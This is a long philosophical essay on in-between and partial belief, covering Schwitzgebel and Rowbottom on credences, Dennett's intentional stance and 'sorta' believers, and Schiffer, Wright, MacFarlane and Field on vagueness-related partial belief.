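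Rowbottom thinks the three cases have little in common. In one, Schwitzgebel lived across the hall from a student called Konstantin in his first year at university. He fully believed then that Konstantin had a certain surname, and at eighty he will have forgotten him. In the years between, he will remember the surname on some occasions and not on others. Rowbottom suggests that this is a case of fading memory and may have little to do with belief. He adds that even as a student Schwitzgebel would have failed to recall the surname when blind drunk, so if patchy recall makes a belief in-between, every belief is in-between. Schwitzgebel can answer the second point by treating drunkenness as an excusing condition, which doesn't apply to a sober man who wants to remember the surname but can't without help.

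The next case is Roshini, a teacher who correctly leaves 1 out when she lists the low prime numbers, but often gives a definition of "prime" that includes it. According to Rowbottom, she simply has inconsistent beliefs, as brilliant people sometimes do. Ellen could also have inconsistent beliefs, since she accepts a rule and knows words that are exceptions to it.

The final example is Antonio, who feels sure that God is involved when a child is born, but finds the idea foolish when the church gossips have invaded his house. Rowbottom objects that these are feelings, and repeats Ramsey's point that strength of feeling is a poor guide to degree of belief. This is a reasonable worry about Antonio, but it weakens Geraldine's case less, because she not only has feelings about Adam but also makes sincere assertions, criticises another parent and confronts her son.

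Rowbottom's main argument is that a person can have different credences in the same proposition given different background information. If D(p, B) is someone's degree of belief in p given background information B, she can consistently have D(p, B) = 0 and D(p, B1) = 1, where B1 is different information. For example, someone may be certain that the kitchen is empty, then become certain that it isn't when she hears a plate smash. She needn't conclude that her earlier opinion was a mistake, because she was always prepared to think somebody was there if she heard such a noise. Bruno de Finetti described learning from experience in this way. If people like Antonio have different information in different situations, their confidence can go from one extreme to the other without needing a special state between belief and disbelief.

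Rowbottom then considers a version of Antonio whose bets on God's existence change with his mood while his evidence stays the same. He thinks this would show only that degrees of belief can be very unstable, perhaps irrationally so. In-between believing might then just be a state in which someone's degree of belief at a time is "highly sensitive to changes in context".

Rowbottom also has a counterexample to the dispositional account. Gilbert Ryle, the philosopher whose work inspired Schwitzgebel's account, listed what goes with believing that some ice is dangerously thin. The believer tells himself and others that it is thin, agrees with people who say so, objects when they deny it and draws conclusions from it. He also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other skaters. A man who skates warily, shudders and imagines disasters, but warns nobody and contradicts nobody, may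 be a prankster who is sure the ice is thin and would love to see someone fall through. His dispositions are mixed even though he is sure of his belief. Rowbottom suggests that a credence, together with some way of updating it, underlies these mixed dispositions.

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel answers that the prankster's malice is an excusing condition, so his silence doesn't count against his belief at all. This seems right, since anyone would expect a man who knows the ice is thin and wants an accident to keep quiet. Geraldine has no such plan to explain her denials. But the answer relies on judgement about which excuses to accept, and Schwitzgebel agrees that there must be limits, because otherwise we could defend any description of anyone by excusing every exception.

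Rowbottom also asks how anyone could measure the "proportion" of a belief's dispositions that a person has, when nobody can list them all. That would be a serious problem for someone who wanted to say that Geraldine is 43 percent of the way to believing that Adam smokes, but Schwitzgebel needs only rough comparisons. He finds single numbers inadequate, partly because he thinks people can be in between in many different respects.

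### A credence, or the way a credence varies?

Having conditional credences of 0 and 1 doesn't by itself make someone a halfway believer. Suppose Dan is certain that the village fair will go ahead if the day is dry and certain that it won't if the day is wet. His credence in dry weather is 0.6, so his credence that the fair will go ahead is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Dan is merely uncertain, like the neighbour. If he wakes up to pouring rain, he will become sure that there will be no fair, and he will still be sure at lunch.

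New information can't easily explain why Geraldine's credence has dropped again by lunch on Wednesday. If she saw Adam's bloodshot eyes on Tuesday night, she presumably still remembers them, so she has all the information she had then. Rowbottom could say that her information also includes where she is, and that her credence that Adam smokes is very low given that she is having lunch with a friend. That would be irrational, because a lunch is no evidence about Adam, but Rowbottom doesn't need her to be rational. Ellen fits his account more easily, as long as her "background information" covers only what she has in mind at the time. If it covers everything she knows, it always includes "anarquista" and doesn't change when she remembers the word.

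Rowbottom's suggestion about sensitivity to context avoids these difficulties, because it allows a credence to change while the evidence stays the same. But sensitivity is not itself a credence. Suppose Adam's football coach has never had any reason to suspect him and has a credence of 0.05 that he smokes. At lunch Geraldine's credence is also 0.05. At two in the morning the coach's credence would be the same, but Geraldine's would not. The difference between them lies in how far their credences would change in other situations. Subtracting a person's lowest credence from her highest would measure this, but it wouldn't measure how confident she is of anything. Geraldine would score 0.9, while the coach and the neighbour would both score 0.

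The formula also needs to specify that halfway belief involves sensitivity to changes that bring no new evidence, such as a change of company or mood, or a reminder of something the person already knows. A juror may be 0.95 confident that the accused is guilty and ready to drop to 0.05 if somebody else confesses. Her credence is highly sensitive to new evidence, but that makes her open-minded without making her any less of a believer. Bea's credence in heads likewise jumped after a single toss, and nobody would call her a halfway believer for that reason.

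With that restriction, Rowbottom has a good case that people can describe Geraldine in terms of credences, without a further kind of attitude. He hasn't shown that she is moderately confident that Adam smokes, and his own formula doesn't require her to be. She could be a halfway believer while having an extreme credence at every moment of the day.

### What Geraldine thinks when she isn't thinking about it

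For much of the day Geraldine doesn't think about Adam, and Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is working intensely on a client's account. The neighbour's credence is 0.4 even when she is weeding the garden, since that is what she would say if the subject came up. But Geraldine's answer depends on who brings it up, so asking her changes the situation that determines her answer. If her husband telephoned, she would defend Adam. If her therapist did, on the right sort of day, she would admit that he smokes.

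Schwitzgebel made this his main objection to Rowbottom, using a different character, Juliet. She is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is more surprised when a black student writes an excellent essay than when anyone else does, and her expectations affect her grading. If her belief shifts from one situation to another, it is unclear what she believes while mowing the lawn. People keep their beliefs when they fall asleep or change the subject, so we need a way to describe her general attitude. Schwitzgebel adds that Juliet can have both reactions at once. She might undervalue a black student's essay on intellectual equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

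In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Rowbottom replies that Juliet's credence needn't change every time her situation does. It may stay the same while she mows the lawn, washes the dishes and sleeps, and change only when she meets or imagines people of other races. He argues that every description of what someone believes has a limited scope, because reading a good book or suffering brain damage could change what they believe. Asking Juliet about her credence while she mows might also change it, which may make it hard to find out, but he thinks this is a weak reason to deny that she has one.

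Rowbottom distinguishes two ways in which credences can shift. In the first, a person's information changes and a different conditional credence becomes active. Kaipeng, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, is a convinced Stoic who argues that death is not bad and then trembles on the battlefield. Rowbottom supposes that Kaipeng's credence that death is bad is 0.1 given that death is far off, and 0.9 given that it is imminent. Kaipeng had both conditional credences all along. In battle he concludes that death is near, the higher one becomes active, and he trembles. He may not have expected this, because people can be wrong about how confident they would be in circumstances they have only imagined.

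In the second kind of shift, the information stays the same and an emotion changes the credence directly. Antonio's credence that God exists might be high when he is in a state of wonder, middling when he is calm and low when he is irritated. Rowbottom suggests that if we were asked what Antonio believes in general, we would usually give our estimate of his credence when he is calm, as we might when describing the self-esteem of a friend with bipolar disorder.

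A calm-state value would give Geraldine a credence at her desk, possibly a middling one, but we could infer little from it about what she will do at lunch or at two in the morning. She may also have more than one such value. She could be calm both when she denies to her friend that Adam smokes and when she says to her therapist that he does.

One objection is that Juliet can have both reactions at once. Rowbottom answers that her credence might be shifting quickly, and that it would be extremely hard to tell fast shifting from an odd mixture of dispositions. He accepts that the shifting view can't be true of every case if people really do have conflicting reactions in a single moment. Tom seems to be an everyday example, since he can say "they're in the new drawer" while opening the old one. Unless we have independent evidence that his credence shifts to match whichever part of him is moving,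 supposing that it does adds nothing to a plain report of what he says and does.

Rowbottom holds only that shifting is a serious possibility in these stories as told, not that it is the probable explanation. Schwitzgebel also allows for some shifting. One of his characters, Ben, reads that the bridge on his route to work has closed, but drives towards it the next morning anyway. Schwitzgebel is willing to say that for a moment, when all his dispositions are in line, Ben fully believes the bridge is closed, and then slips back into an in-between state. The two philosophers agree that a person's state can change quickly, but disagree about whether a credence captures it at each moment.

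### Stored beliefs that don't always surface

Many philosophers would explain these cases by what is happening inside the head. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, defend the view that beliefs are stored representations, and they think Schwitzgebel's examples need different explanations. On their view, the information about Konstantin's name is still in the brain, since a hint can bring it back, but the person can't always retrieve it. Antonio has two conflicting beliefs, one of which guides him in church and the other in debates. Ben and Juliet have conscious beliefs that conflict with habits, or with information that only some unconscious part of the mind can use. As evidence that the mind can be divided in this way, Moore and Botterill cite blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual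 field yet steer around objects there.

None of these explanations relies on middling confidence. Tom may have a firm belief about the new drawer and an equally firm habit left over from the old one. Geraldine may have stored both "Adam smokes" and "Adam doesn't smoke", with each guiding her in different company. Schwitzgebel objects to this last kind of explanation because calling someone a believer in both a proposition and its denial is confusing until we say in which respects she acts on each, and adds nothing once we have. Moore and Botterill would answer that it adds information about the cause of her behavior. If two stored representations are competing, we can ask why one of them guides her rather than the other, and a list of dispositions doesn't explain that.

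They also object to stereotypes more generally, on the grounds that what people do because of a belief depends on everything else they think and want. Socrates believed that his cup contained enough hemlock to kill him, and he drank it. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may leap out of bed to catch a train or go back to sleep, and it is hard to say what anyone typically does because they believe that Napoleon died on St Helena. In their view, defining a belief by its usual effects is like defining the distance between two towns by how long the journey takes on various kinds of transport. Schwitzgebel can reply that his clusters include feelings and inferences as well as actions, so a woman who believes that it is 6.30 will at least be surprised to hear the nine o'clock news. But the cluster for the belief about Napoleon does seem small.

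This is a strong objection to Schwitzgebel's theory of what beliefs are, but it does not support the idea that Geraldine is 40 or 60 percent confident. Moore and Botterill also accept that there may be no clear answer to what a person "really" believes. A representation might affect behaviour only in rare circumstances, or only through one subsystem, and they see no need for a rule about how much influence it must have before the person counts as believing it. Schwitzgebel had already suggested that people who explain belief by stored representations should expect halfway cases, because a representation can perform some of the functions of a belief but not all.

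### Full confidence in something half understood

Geraldine and Ellen fully understand what they are divided about. The child who says "Daddy is a doctor" has no doubts, but she only partly understands what she is saying. *Content as Possible Worlds* (2008) quotes Robert Stalnaker's explanation of such a case. Stalnaker treats understanding a statement as the ability to sort possibilities into those where it is true and those where it is false. The child can do this within a limited range. She can tell a world where her father treats sick people from one where he drives a bus, and she knows which kind the actual world is. She may not know how to sort a world where he treats sick people without a licence, or one where he has a doctorate in history. As she grows up she will be able to sort more of these worlds, and for Stalnaker this is what her growth in understanding consists of.

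Suppose we describe to a child ten ways her father might spend his working life, and she sorts six of them as a doctor's work or not, as an adult would, but is lost with the other four. She only partly grasps the proposition that Daddy is a doctor, but she is sure of it and would stake all her sweets on it, so it would be a mistake to give her a credence of 0.6. An adult who has just moved in next door might sort all ten correctly, and so grasp the proposition completely, but be only 60 percent sure that it is true, having seen the father once with a stethoscope.

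Schwitzgebel gives a similar example of a girl studying for a test. She remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but she isn't sure whether they were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. She will get the date right in a quiz but won't conclude that Europeans landed there. Schwitzgebel says we might describe her as believing that the Pilgrims landed there in 1620 if we were predicting her quiz score, but might not in other contexts.

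Someone who wants to explain everything with credences could reply that the child fully believes a simpler proposition, perhaps that Daddy makes sick people better. She would then have a credence of 1 in that proposition and no credence in the adult's, so she wouldn't halfway believe anything. But "makes sick people better" raises the same problem, since she may not know whether it covers a vet or a pharmacist. There may be no proposition that fits her understanding exactly. Even if there were, we would still want to say how close it came to what adults mean by "doctor", and her confidence doesn't measure that.

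Partial understanding is also very common. In the Big Think talk, Dennett doubted that anybody ever believes anything "full bore". Many adults are certain that their phone contains a processor but could say little about what a processor is. If partial understanding always made belief halfway, most of what people believe about technology, medicine and the law would be only halfway believed. It seems more sensible to let the required level of understanding vary with the purpose, as Schwitzgebel does with the girl and her quiz.

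A child can have limited understanding and limited confidence at the same time. Suppose the doctor's daughter has never seen her father in a white coat, and a classmate tells her that all doctors wear them. Her credence that Daddy is a doctor may then fall from nearly 1 to 0.6, though she understands what a doctor is no worse than before.

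## What would it mean to be a believer to a degree?

Geraldine, Tom and the doctor's daughter each have thousands of ordinary beliefs and one that is hard to classify. It isn't clear whether a chess program or a bacterium has any beliefs at all. Daniel Dennett's account of belief gives "being a believer to a degree" a fairly definite meaning, and we can use it to work out how that degree differs from a credence.

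### Dennett's chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how someone playing against a chess computer should predict its next move. In principle she could trace the electricity through its circuits or follow its program line by line, but the best chess computers had already become too complicated for even their designers to do this. Her best hope was to suppose that the machine wants to win and has information about the board, and then work out the most sensible move. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. The player starts by assuming that the machine is rational, as she would with a new acquaintance, and lowers her estimate of its rationality when it blunders. She often can't narrow its options to one move, but she can ignore most of the legal moves because only a few are reasonable.

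At that time Dennett avoided saying that the computer really had beliefs. The player would predict the same moves whether she called what she ascribed to the computer beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and held that any system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. On his view, a system believes a particular proposition if the best (most predictive) interpretation of the system includes that belief.

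This seems to make belief depend on who is doing the predicting. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who know physics so well that they can predict everything we do particle by particle, without considering what we believe. From their point of view, we might not be believers. Dennett replies that they would be missing something real. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's finger as he telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors, yet fail to see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Observers are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. So if something is a believer to a degree on this view, the degree is a fact about the system and doesn't depend on how clever the observer is.

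### "Sorta" believers

Dennett's definition leaves room for degrees, because a system can be more or less predictable, over a wider or narrower range of behaviour. His simplest case is a thermostat, to which we might playfully grant about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Dennett points out that even this is too generous, because nothing about the device is specific to heat, and it could also control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

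Suppose engineers give a simple thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December. They also let it choose its fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job, and makes it more reasonable to say that it has beliefs about heat and about the room it is in. Dennett sees "no magic moment" at which a simple thermostat turns into something that really represents the world.

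Dennett later called such in-between systems "sorta" believers. In his 2012 essay *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, he writes that a computer's processor sorta understands addition, because it reliably adds when a program calls for it, and that a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. He attributes sorta beliefs and desires even to the simplest bacterium. His model is evolution, in which sorta mammals came before mammals, with no principled line between them.

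"Sorta" here describes how fully a system understands something, not how confident it is. A chess program that only sorta understands that its queen is in danger may still move the queen to safety every time. A grandmaster can fully understand what the danger would be while being only 60 percent sure that her queen is in danger.

Fred Dretske set a stricter standard that excluded bacteria, because he thought that having beliefs requires learning. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, illustrates Dretske's account with a rat in a box where pressing a bar produces food only while a light is on. Some state in the rat's brain occurs when the light is on, but at first it has no connection with pressing bars. Through training, the state comes to cause bar-pressing because it indicates the light, and indicating the light becomes its function. Stich describes the result as "a belief, or at least a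 proto-belief".

Dretske thought it was only a verbal question how many of these states an animal needs, and how well connected they must be, before we call it a believer. Two biologists might agree about everything the rat can learn and do, while one calls it a believer and the other calls it a proto-believer. More experiments wouldn't settle which word to use. How rich the rat's representations are is still a scientific question, and Dretske's remark applies only to how rich they must be before we use the word "believer". Dennett and Dretske may therefore disagree less about the bacterium than their descriptions suggest.

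### Ten tickets on rain

An example shows how the two kinds of degree differ. Suppose A, B and C are each offered ten tickets that pay $1 each if it rains tomorrow, priced at 5, 15, 25 cents and so on up to 95. Assuming all three want only to make money, a credence of 0.5 in rain predicts that an agent will buy every ticket below 50 cents and refuse the rest. A credence of 0.9 predicts a cutoff at 90 cents. For each agent, we can look for the cutoff that correctly predicts the most choices.

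| Agent | Tickets bought | Best cutoff | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All those below 50 cents | 50 cents | 10 of 10 |
| B | All those below 90 cents | 90 cents | 10 of 10 |
| C | Only those at 15, 35, 45, 75 and 95 cents | 50 cents | 6 of 10 |

A cutoff of 50 correctly predicts six of C's ten choices: the purchases at 15, 35 and 45 cents and the refusals at 55, 65 and 85. A cutoff of 40 or 60 would correctly predict only five, and a cutoff of 90 only four.

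A and B have different credences, but the best interpretation of each fits equally well. A and C have the same best-fitting credence, but it fits A perfectly and C badly. On a view like Dennett's, then, a credence is a value within the best interpretation of a system, and the system is a believer to the degree that this interpretation fits it. An agent with a credence of 0.1 could therefore be exactly as predictable as A or B.

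C's score of six out of ten is even worse than it looks, because nobody can score below five. Either "buys nothing" or "buys everything" will predict at least half of the choices. Someone who tossed a coin over each ticket would score about seven on average, since we pick the cutoff after seeing what was bought. So we have no reason to think that C has a credence of 0.5 in rain, even though fifty cents is the cutoff that best predicts C's choices. The score also doesn't mean that C is 60 percent confident of anything, or 60 percent of a believer.

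Ten choices are too few to show how much of a believer someone is. C might be Ana, who buys tickets whose prices remind her of family birthdays. An interpretation that included this whim would predict all ten choices, and she would be as much a believer as ever. The degree to which a system is a believer depends on how well the best interpretation fits everything the system does.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) also makes credences part of an interpretation. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters. To interpret a system in this way, we pair each of its internal states with probabilities for facts it can't observe directly, and we model how those facts produce the system's inputs. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input changes the system's state, the paired probabilities change as Bayes' rule requires.

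This is easy to satisfy. Suppose two mechanical counters beside a coin-tossing booth both start at 1. The left one goes up by one after each head and the right one after each tail. If we treat the two readings as the parameters of Bea's opinion about her coin, the counters match her credence in heads after every toss. But nobody would take a pair of counters for a believer. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) accepts that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, so finding one can't be enough to make the system a believer.

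### A one-line rule that behaves like A

The most obvious objection to measuring believers by fit is that a very simple program could do everything A did. A program with the single line "buy if the price is below 50 cents" would score ten out of ten. People usually score lower, and even Dennett admits that the intentional stance can't predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell. If the degree to which something is a believer were just the percentage of correct predictions, the program would be more of a believer than the trader.

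One reply is that the fit must hold across many kinds of task. If a similar program matches B by buying every ticket below 90 cents, and is then offered ten more tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry, it will buy those up to 85 cents as well. It will therefore pay $1.70 for the two 85-cent tickets, which together are certain to return $1. Every credence in rain from 0.1 to 0.9 now predicts only twelve of its twenty choices, so the fit is much worse and no single credence is best.

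The program that matches A passes this test by luck, because someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain should also have a credence of 0.5 in dry weather. It fails when the sky turns black, because it still doesn't buy a ticket at 55 cents. It also does nothing else that a belief about rain could help predict, such as taking an umbrella or bringing in the washing.

We could rescue the interpretation by supposing that the program thinks black skies have nothing to do with rain. An example from Dennett shows what is wrong with this. We might say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that, and we made up the belief and the desire to match. Likewise, we invented the program's opinion about black skies only after seeing what the program did.

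The chess computer also does poorly on the requirement of range. Dennett called its rationality "pinched and artificial" because it can only play chess.

A second reply is that talk of beliefs must add something to a simpler mechanical description. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, calls this the unity condition. He holds that we may explain behaviour by thoughts and wants only if they bring together episodes that no single mechanical rule covers. His thermostat closes its switch at 66 degrees and opens it at 70. That rule accounts for everything the thermostat does, so saying that it wants the room to be at 68 adds nothing to the explanation.

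Animals can fail the condition too. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, imagines one that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. We can explain that without mentioning a desire for food. A predator, by contrast, may run, dig, climb or keep still in response to many different sights, smells and sounds, and these movements have little in common except that each is likely to get it something to eat. Anyone who recognizes this pattern can predict that it will go after a rabbit somehow, without knowing which muscles it will use.

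Christopher Peacocke objected that, by this standard, a creature with only one way of catching flies would have no thoughts about them. Bennett accepts this if only one kind of stimulus sets off the movement, and thinks most people would too. If the creature makes the same movement in response to many different clues, it can still meet the standard. Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that a creature could stop counting as a believer when scientists discovered how it worked. Bennett answers that this depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone has found it.

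Bennett treats the justification for belief talk as a matter of degree. It is fully justified when thousands of mechanisms lie behind one pattern of behaviour, and only "so-so" in many cases between that and a single mechanism. But he thinks some things fall below the scale altogether, including thermostats, which Dennett places at its very lowest end. Since the two agree on how thermostats work, Dretske could reasonably say that they disagree about where to draw a boundary.

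We can also compare the two kinds of description by their simplicity. According to *Agents and Devices* (2018), a falling stone is easier to predict with Newton's physics than by supposing that it wants to reach the ground, because we would still have to explain why it wants to follow a parabola. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go, can play well without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would consist largely of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes six words. We therefore have a strong reason to take the intentional stance toward the network, even though it only reacts to the current position.

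The Go network does very well by this test but badly on range, since it only plays Go. There is no obvious way to weigh the two against each other. We can still say that a ten-year-old is more of a believer than the network, and that the network is more of one than the one-line program. It would be much harder to say what "37 percent of a believer" means. Anyone who wants a number, including researchers who measure this sort of fit in language models, has to decide which tasks to include and how much each should count.

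### If belief is all or nothing

Not everyone accepts that there can be sorta believers. Jerry Fodor and others defend the representational account, and philosophers sometimes describe a stored belief as being in the "belief box". Dennett compares the strictest version of this idea to having a particular virus, which a person either has or doesn't. On such a view, a creature is a believer if and only if it has at least one representation in its belief box. Calling a lobster "half a believer" would then be a mistake, unless the speaker only meant that they were unsure whether it was a believer.

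Stored representations would explain why the intentional stance works so well on people. Dennett himself expected some loose version of this view to prove correct, because he couldn't see how else a finite brain could learn new words and behaviours almost without limit. But he thinks that predictability is what makes something a believer, and that stored representations probably explain how people come to be so predictable.

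The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alien, Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. He behaves just as a human would, but suppose that he has no representations of the right sort inside him. Dennett would have to count him as a believer, whereas a strict defender of the belief box would have to deny that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, however sensibly he discusses the game. Many people will find that denial hard to accept. The defender can answer that nothing could behave like Rudolfo without such representations, in which case we can learn less from the example than it seems.

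Even if being a believer is all or nothing, credences can be graded. Each stored sentence might carry a weight, so that Ana's belief box contains "the shop is open" with a weight of 0.5 and "today is Sunday" with a weight of 1. Both sentences are fully stored, just as two people can both have a virus although one has far more of it in her blood.

This view may be difficult to keep free of borderline cases. Some representations have only some of the functions of a belief, and others have unclear content. Stich's example is birds that learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which store a foul-tasting poison. Viceroy butterflies look the same but don't store the poison. At one end of a region there are only monarchs, so a bird there has an internal state that indicates monarchs. At the other end both are common, and the same internal state indicates only that a butterfly is a monarch or a viceroy.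 In the middle, where viceroys are rare, there seems to be no principled way to decide which of these the state indicates. A bird there may still avoid every such butterfly without hesitation, so this isn't a case of middling confidence.

If someone found a sharp line between believers and everything else, the two notions would be easier to tell apart. Whether something is a believer would be a yes-or-no question, but we would still need a number to say how confident it is.

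### Four combinations

We can assign something a middling or an extreme degree of belief, however clear or doubtful it is that the thing is a believer at all. Many chess programs display an estimate of their chance of winning, which makes them convenient to compare with Ana.

| | Middling number | Extreme number |
|---|---|---|
| Clear believer | Ana is 50 percent sure that the hardware shop is open. | Ana is practically certain that today is Sunday. |
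| Doubtful believer | A chess program shows a 50 percent chance of winning at the start of a game. | The same program shows 99 percent when it is a queen ahead. |

Capturing a queen can raise the program's estimate of its chance of winning from 50 to 99 percent, but the program still only plays chess. On Dennett's view, to make it a clearer case of a believer, engineers would have to give it more ways to get information about the world and act in it, as in the thermostat example.

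## When we are unsure whether something has beliefs, what are we unsure of?

Ruth keeps two unusual sea creatures in an aquarium, and when visitors ask whether they have beliefs, she answers "fifty-fifty" about both. The striped one belongs to one of two equally common species that look exactly alike. Animals of one species learn mazes, remember who feeds them and hide food from rivals, and Ruth is sure that they have beliefs. Animals of the other do nothing but wave their tentacles when they detect a certain chemical, and she is sure that they have none. She is therefore 50 percent confident that the striped creature is fully a believer.

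The other creature has spots, and Ruth has studied its species for twenty years. It learns some things but not others, and it rarely combines two things it has learned. She is certain that it is a borderline case of a believer.

### What evidence could settle

A genetic test would settle whether the striped creature has beliefs, and Ruth's credence that it does would go to 0 or 1. No test would do the same for the spotted creature, because she already knows everything relevant about it. She might discover that it is much cleverer than she thought, but then she would have learned that it wasn't a borderline case. Biologists could agree to count spotted creatures as believers, but they would be deciding how to use the word "believer".

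The two states are especially easy to confuse when the number is low. Suppose the maze-learning species is the rarer one, so that a striped creature is only 20 percent likely to have beliefs. This doesn't mean that it has 20 percent of what belief takes. If Ruth had a hundred striped creatures, she would expect about twenty complete believers and eighty animals with no beliefs. A hundred animals that each had a fifth of what belief takes might not include any believers. Similarly, someone with $200,000 has 20 percent of what it takes to be a millionaire, but there is no chance that she is one. A newspaper that changed "20 percent likely to have beliefs" to "20 percent a believer" would misdescribe every striped creature and use a scale of believerhood that nobody has defined.

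"Fifty-fifty" is a sensible answer about the striped creature. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a sensible answer about the spotted one.

### A line that nobody can find

Epistemicists think that vague words have sharp boundaries but we can't know where they are. On this view, the spotted creature either has beliefs or lacks them, and calling it a borderline case means nobody can find out which.

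There is a short argument that, even when we are unsure whether a creature has beliefs, there is a fact about whether it does. Either the creature has beliefs or it doesn't. If it does, it is a fact that it does, and if it doesn't, it is a fact that it doesn't. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, calls this argument "Williamson's puzzle" because Timothy Williamson has been a main proponent of it.

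If epistemicists are right, Ruth is ignorant of a different fact about each creature. She doesn't know what sort of animal the striped one is, whereas she knows exactly what sort the spotted one is but not which side of the line between believers and non-believers it falls on. She could have an ordinary credence of 0.5 that each has beliefs.

Field finds epistemicism "beyond belief", because it treats questions that have no definite answer as if they had answers we can't discover. Physicists think there are facts about the inside of a black hole that nobody outside could ever learn. But once we know all about a moderately wealthy man's money, whether he counts as rich doesn't seem to be a hidden fact of that kind. The same seems true of whether the spotted creature has beliefs. Epistemicists can reply that this is only an intuition, and that their view lets us keep ordinary logic. But Field's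 own theory also keeps ordinary logic, so that isn't a reason to prefer their view to his.

### A second kind of partial belief

Stephen Schiffer thinks that Ruth has two different kinds of partial belief. She has standard partial belief, or ordinary credence, about the striped creature and what he calls vagueness-related partial belief about the spotted one. In the second case, she is pulled towards both "yes" and "no", without thinking that either is definitely the answer.

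Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, describes several differences between standard and vagueness-related partial belief. Someone with a standard partial belief usually thinks that better evidence exists, whereas Ruth couldn't be in a better position to judge the spotted creature. Someone with a standard partial belief also has beliefs about likelihood. If a line of soldiers marches past, each shorter than the last, Wright thinks it is a conceptual mistake to say that each is less likely to be tall than the one before. If that is right, Ruth shouldn't tell visitors that the spotted creature is 50 percent likely to have beliefs.

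Schiffer's main evidence concerns claims joined by "and". MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, illustrates it with two coins. If someone is about to toss both, we should have a credence of 0.5 that the first will land heads, 0.5 that the second will land tails, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that both will happen. Suppose instead that the first coin is borderline shiny and the second is borderline old, and that we half believe each claim. It doesn't seem irrational to also half believe the combined claim that the first is shiny and the second is old.

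Ruth's credence that the striped creature has beliefs and that a coin will land heads should be 0.25. If the spotted creature is also a borderline case of a large animal, Schiffer would let her believe to degree 0.5 that it is large and has beliefs, because on his rule a vagueness-related belief in "p and q" has the lower of the degrees for p and for q. For ten unrelated borderline claims, each believed to degree 0.5, the rule still gives 0.5 for all ten together, while multiplying the degrees would give less than 0.001.

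Wright points out a problem for epistemicists, who think there is a hidden fact about whether a borderline case is fat or bald. Suppose we can see a man but can't weigh him or count his hairs. If we are 60 percent confident that he weighs more than 220 pounds, and 60 percent confident that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs, we should be only 36 percent confident of both, so we should lean towards accepting each claim but against accepting them together. If there were also hidden facts about whether he is fat and whether he is bald, the risk of error would compound in the same way, and people mildly inclined to call him fat and mildly inclined to call him bald should be reluctant to call him fat and bald. They usually aren't.

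An epistemicist can answer that people are simply careless about borderline cases. A character in Wright's later paper *On the Characterisation of Borderline Cases* makes this reply harder to dismiss. Tim is a convinced epistemicist who does multiply his confidence down, and he plainly understands words like "bald" as well as anyone. Another character, Hugh, holds every opinion with complete conviction but otherwise uses vague words normally. Wright concludes that a person can understand a vague word without having Schiffer's special attitude.

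Schiffer also wanted to use this attitude to explain what a borderline case is. Roughly, a creature is a borderline believer if someone who knew all the relevant facts could have a vagueness-related partial belief that it has beliefs. Wright objects that people could have the attitude for irrelevant reasons. For example, a neurological disorder might give someone a vagueness-related partial belief that it will snow tomorrow. Schiffer therefore required the attitude to result from the person's concept. But then whatever feature of the concept produces the attitude would seem to explain vagueness, rather than the attitude itself. So if Ruth's visitors feel torn about whether an animal has beliefs, their reaction is some evidence that it is a borderline believer but doesn't make it one.

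MacFarlane likes the idea of two kinds of partial belief, but shows that Schiffer's rules for them don't work. We can adapt one of his examples about two men's heights. Suppose the spotted creature has a plain brown relative with slightly less of everything that having beliefs requires. Ruth believes to degree 0.5 that the spotted creature has beliefs, and to degree 0.4 that the brown one does. By Schiffer's rule for "not", she should also believe to degree 0.5 that the spotted creature doesn't have beliefs. His rule for "and" then gives 0.4 both for "both have beliefs" and for "the brown one has beliefs and the spotted one doesn't". But the second claim is absurd, since the brown creature has less of everything required.

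The rules also go wrong when someone has both kinds of partial belief in the same claim. Schiffer says that the four degrees, two for the claim and two for its negation, must add up to 1. Suppose a visitor has standard degrees of 0.3 for a claim and 0.2 for its negation, the same vagueness-related degrees, and the same four degrees for a second, unrelated claim. Under the rules that MacFarlane extracts from Schiffer's examples, her four degrees for the conjunction of the two claims and its negation add up to 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.95 instead of 1. The rules are therefore inconsistent, although someone might still find better ones.

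### Confidence that doesn't add up to 1

Field thinks it is unsatisfactory to have two kinds of partial belief with separate laws. His theory has only one kind, but he drops the rule that a person's confidence in a claim and in its negation must add up to 1.

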